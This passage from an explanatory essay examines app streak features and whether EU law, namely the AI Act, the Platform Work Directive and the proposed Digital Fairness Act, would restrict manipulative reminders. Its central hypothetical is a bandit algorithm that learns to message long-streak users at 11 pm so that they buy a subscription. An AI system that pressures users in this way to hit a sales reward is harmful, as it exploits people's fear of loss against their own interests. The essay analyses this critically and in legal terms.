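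The participants also predicted what strangers would do, whereas someone deciding whether to turn on a streak predicts her own reactions and may know that she hates losing things. Still, most participants did not see the risk even when a researcher asked them to think about it, and a user who taps "Accept" on a new phone probably thinks about it less. Her agreement is reasonable evidence that she wants the reward now, but poor evidence that she has considered how she will feel about Spanish in two years.

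Asking the learner again later would help, because by then she would have some experience of the reward. It would work best if she could stop without losing anything. If she has a 300-day streak and is asked "Would you like to keep your streak?", she may say yes only because she doesn't want to lose it.

### What European law covers

Suppose a language app uses a bandit algorithm to choose the time and wording of each reminder. The algorithm gets credit only when a user buys the €60 annual subscription within a day. After millions of attempts, it has learned to message people with long streaks at 11 pm, telling them truthfully that their streak ends in an hour and that subscribers can protect theirs. A woman with a 200-day streak pays the €60, although she had meant to stay on the free version.

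Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

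The reminder meets some of these conditions better than others. An algorithm that learns from data probably counts as an AI system, but a fixed rule to message everyone at 11 pm probably would not. The message also led her to subscribe when she otherwise would not have. But it didn't deceive her, and lawyers could argue about whether a technique that an algorithm found and no employee planned is purposeful. She also knew the price and what she would get, so it is debatable whether the message impaired her ability to decide.

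Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. A payment of €60 and an anxious evening are unlikely to qualify. The Act also counts harm to groups, and if 100,000 people subscribed after such a reminder, they would pay €6 million. But ordinary advertising produces similar sums, and the Act's preamble excludes common commercial practices that are otherwise legal. The case would be stronger if the reminders kept vulnerable users awake for months. If the woman only lost interest in Spanish, she would struggle to prove that the reminder caused it or that the loss was significant.

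The Platform Work Directive doesn't apply to her, because it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Suppose a delivery platform sends a courier a similar message at 9 pm, warning that a 20-day streak of shifts and its bonus will end unless the courier works tonight. The bonus affects the courier's earnings, so the platform would have to tell the courier that it uses an automated system and explain the main factors behind the system's decisions. People at the company would also have to review the system's effects on workers at least every two years.

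If the courier is legally an employee, the platform may not use such a system in a way that puts undue pressure on her. This rule is closer to cognitive evaluation theory than anything in the AI Act, and she would not have to show significant harm. The rule doesn't protect couriers who are genuinely self-employed, though the directive also makes it easier for them to establish that they are employees. It doesn't cover a warehouse run by an ordinary employer.

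The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would fit the language app best, but it isn't law yet. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and a proposed law on children's safety online are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

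Article 10 has no threshold of significant harm, so a regulator could act on the reminder even if each user lost only €60. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, the kind of choice that consumer law protects. The rules could therefore cover a reminder that kept the woman coming back even if she bought nothing. For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

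According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, services would also have to let users turn off features that are meant to encourage compulsive use or that foreseeably do so. A Russian news report, *Сова Duolingo больше не будет нервировать* (Москаль, 2026), lists streaks and autoplaying videos among these features. If that is right, the woman could switch off her streak and would then have none to lose when the 11 pm message arrived.

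The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and they may change it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. Until then, regulators must rely on the 2005 consumer directive it would replace. That directive already bans unfair commercial practices, but it is less clear than the proposal about whether a truthful reminder can be one.

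ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the proposal because the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It also argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make even books and television count as addictive. The point about evidence is fair, since the research on streaks shows that people come back, not that they are addicted. But the case against the 11 pm reminder doesn't depend on addiction, because a feature can put pressure on people without making them ill.

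Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. She advises European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules. The off switch, for example, helps a learner who has noticed that her streak makes her anxious and is willing to give it up. It is less useful to someone who doesn't foresee any harm, like most of the people Murayama's team asked, and useless to someone who now cares more about the streak than about Spanish. If streaks were off by default, nobody would have to give up a streak they had spent 200 days building, although many people would still turn the feature on.
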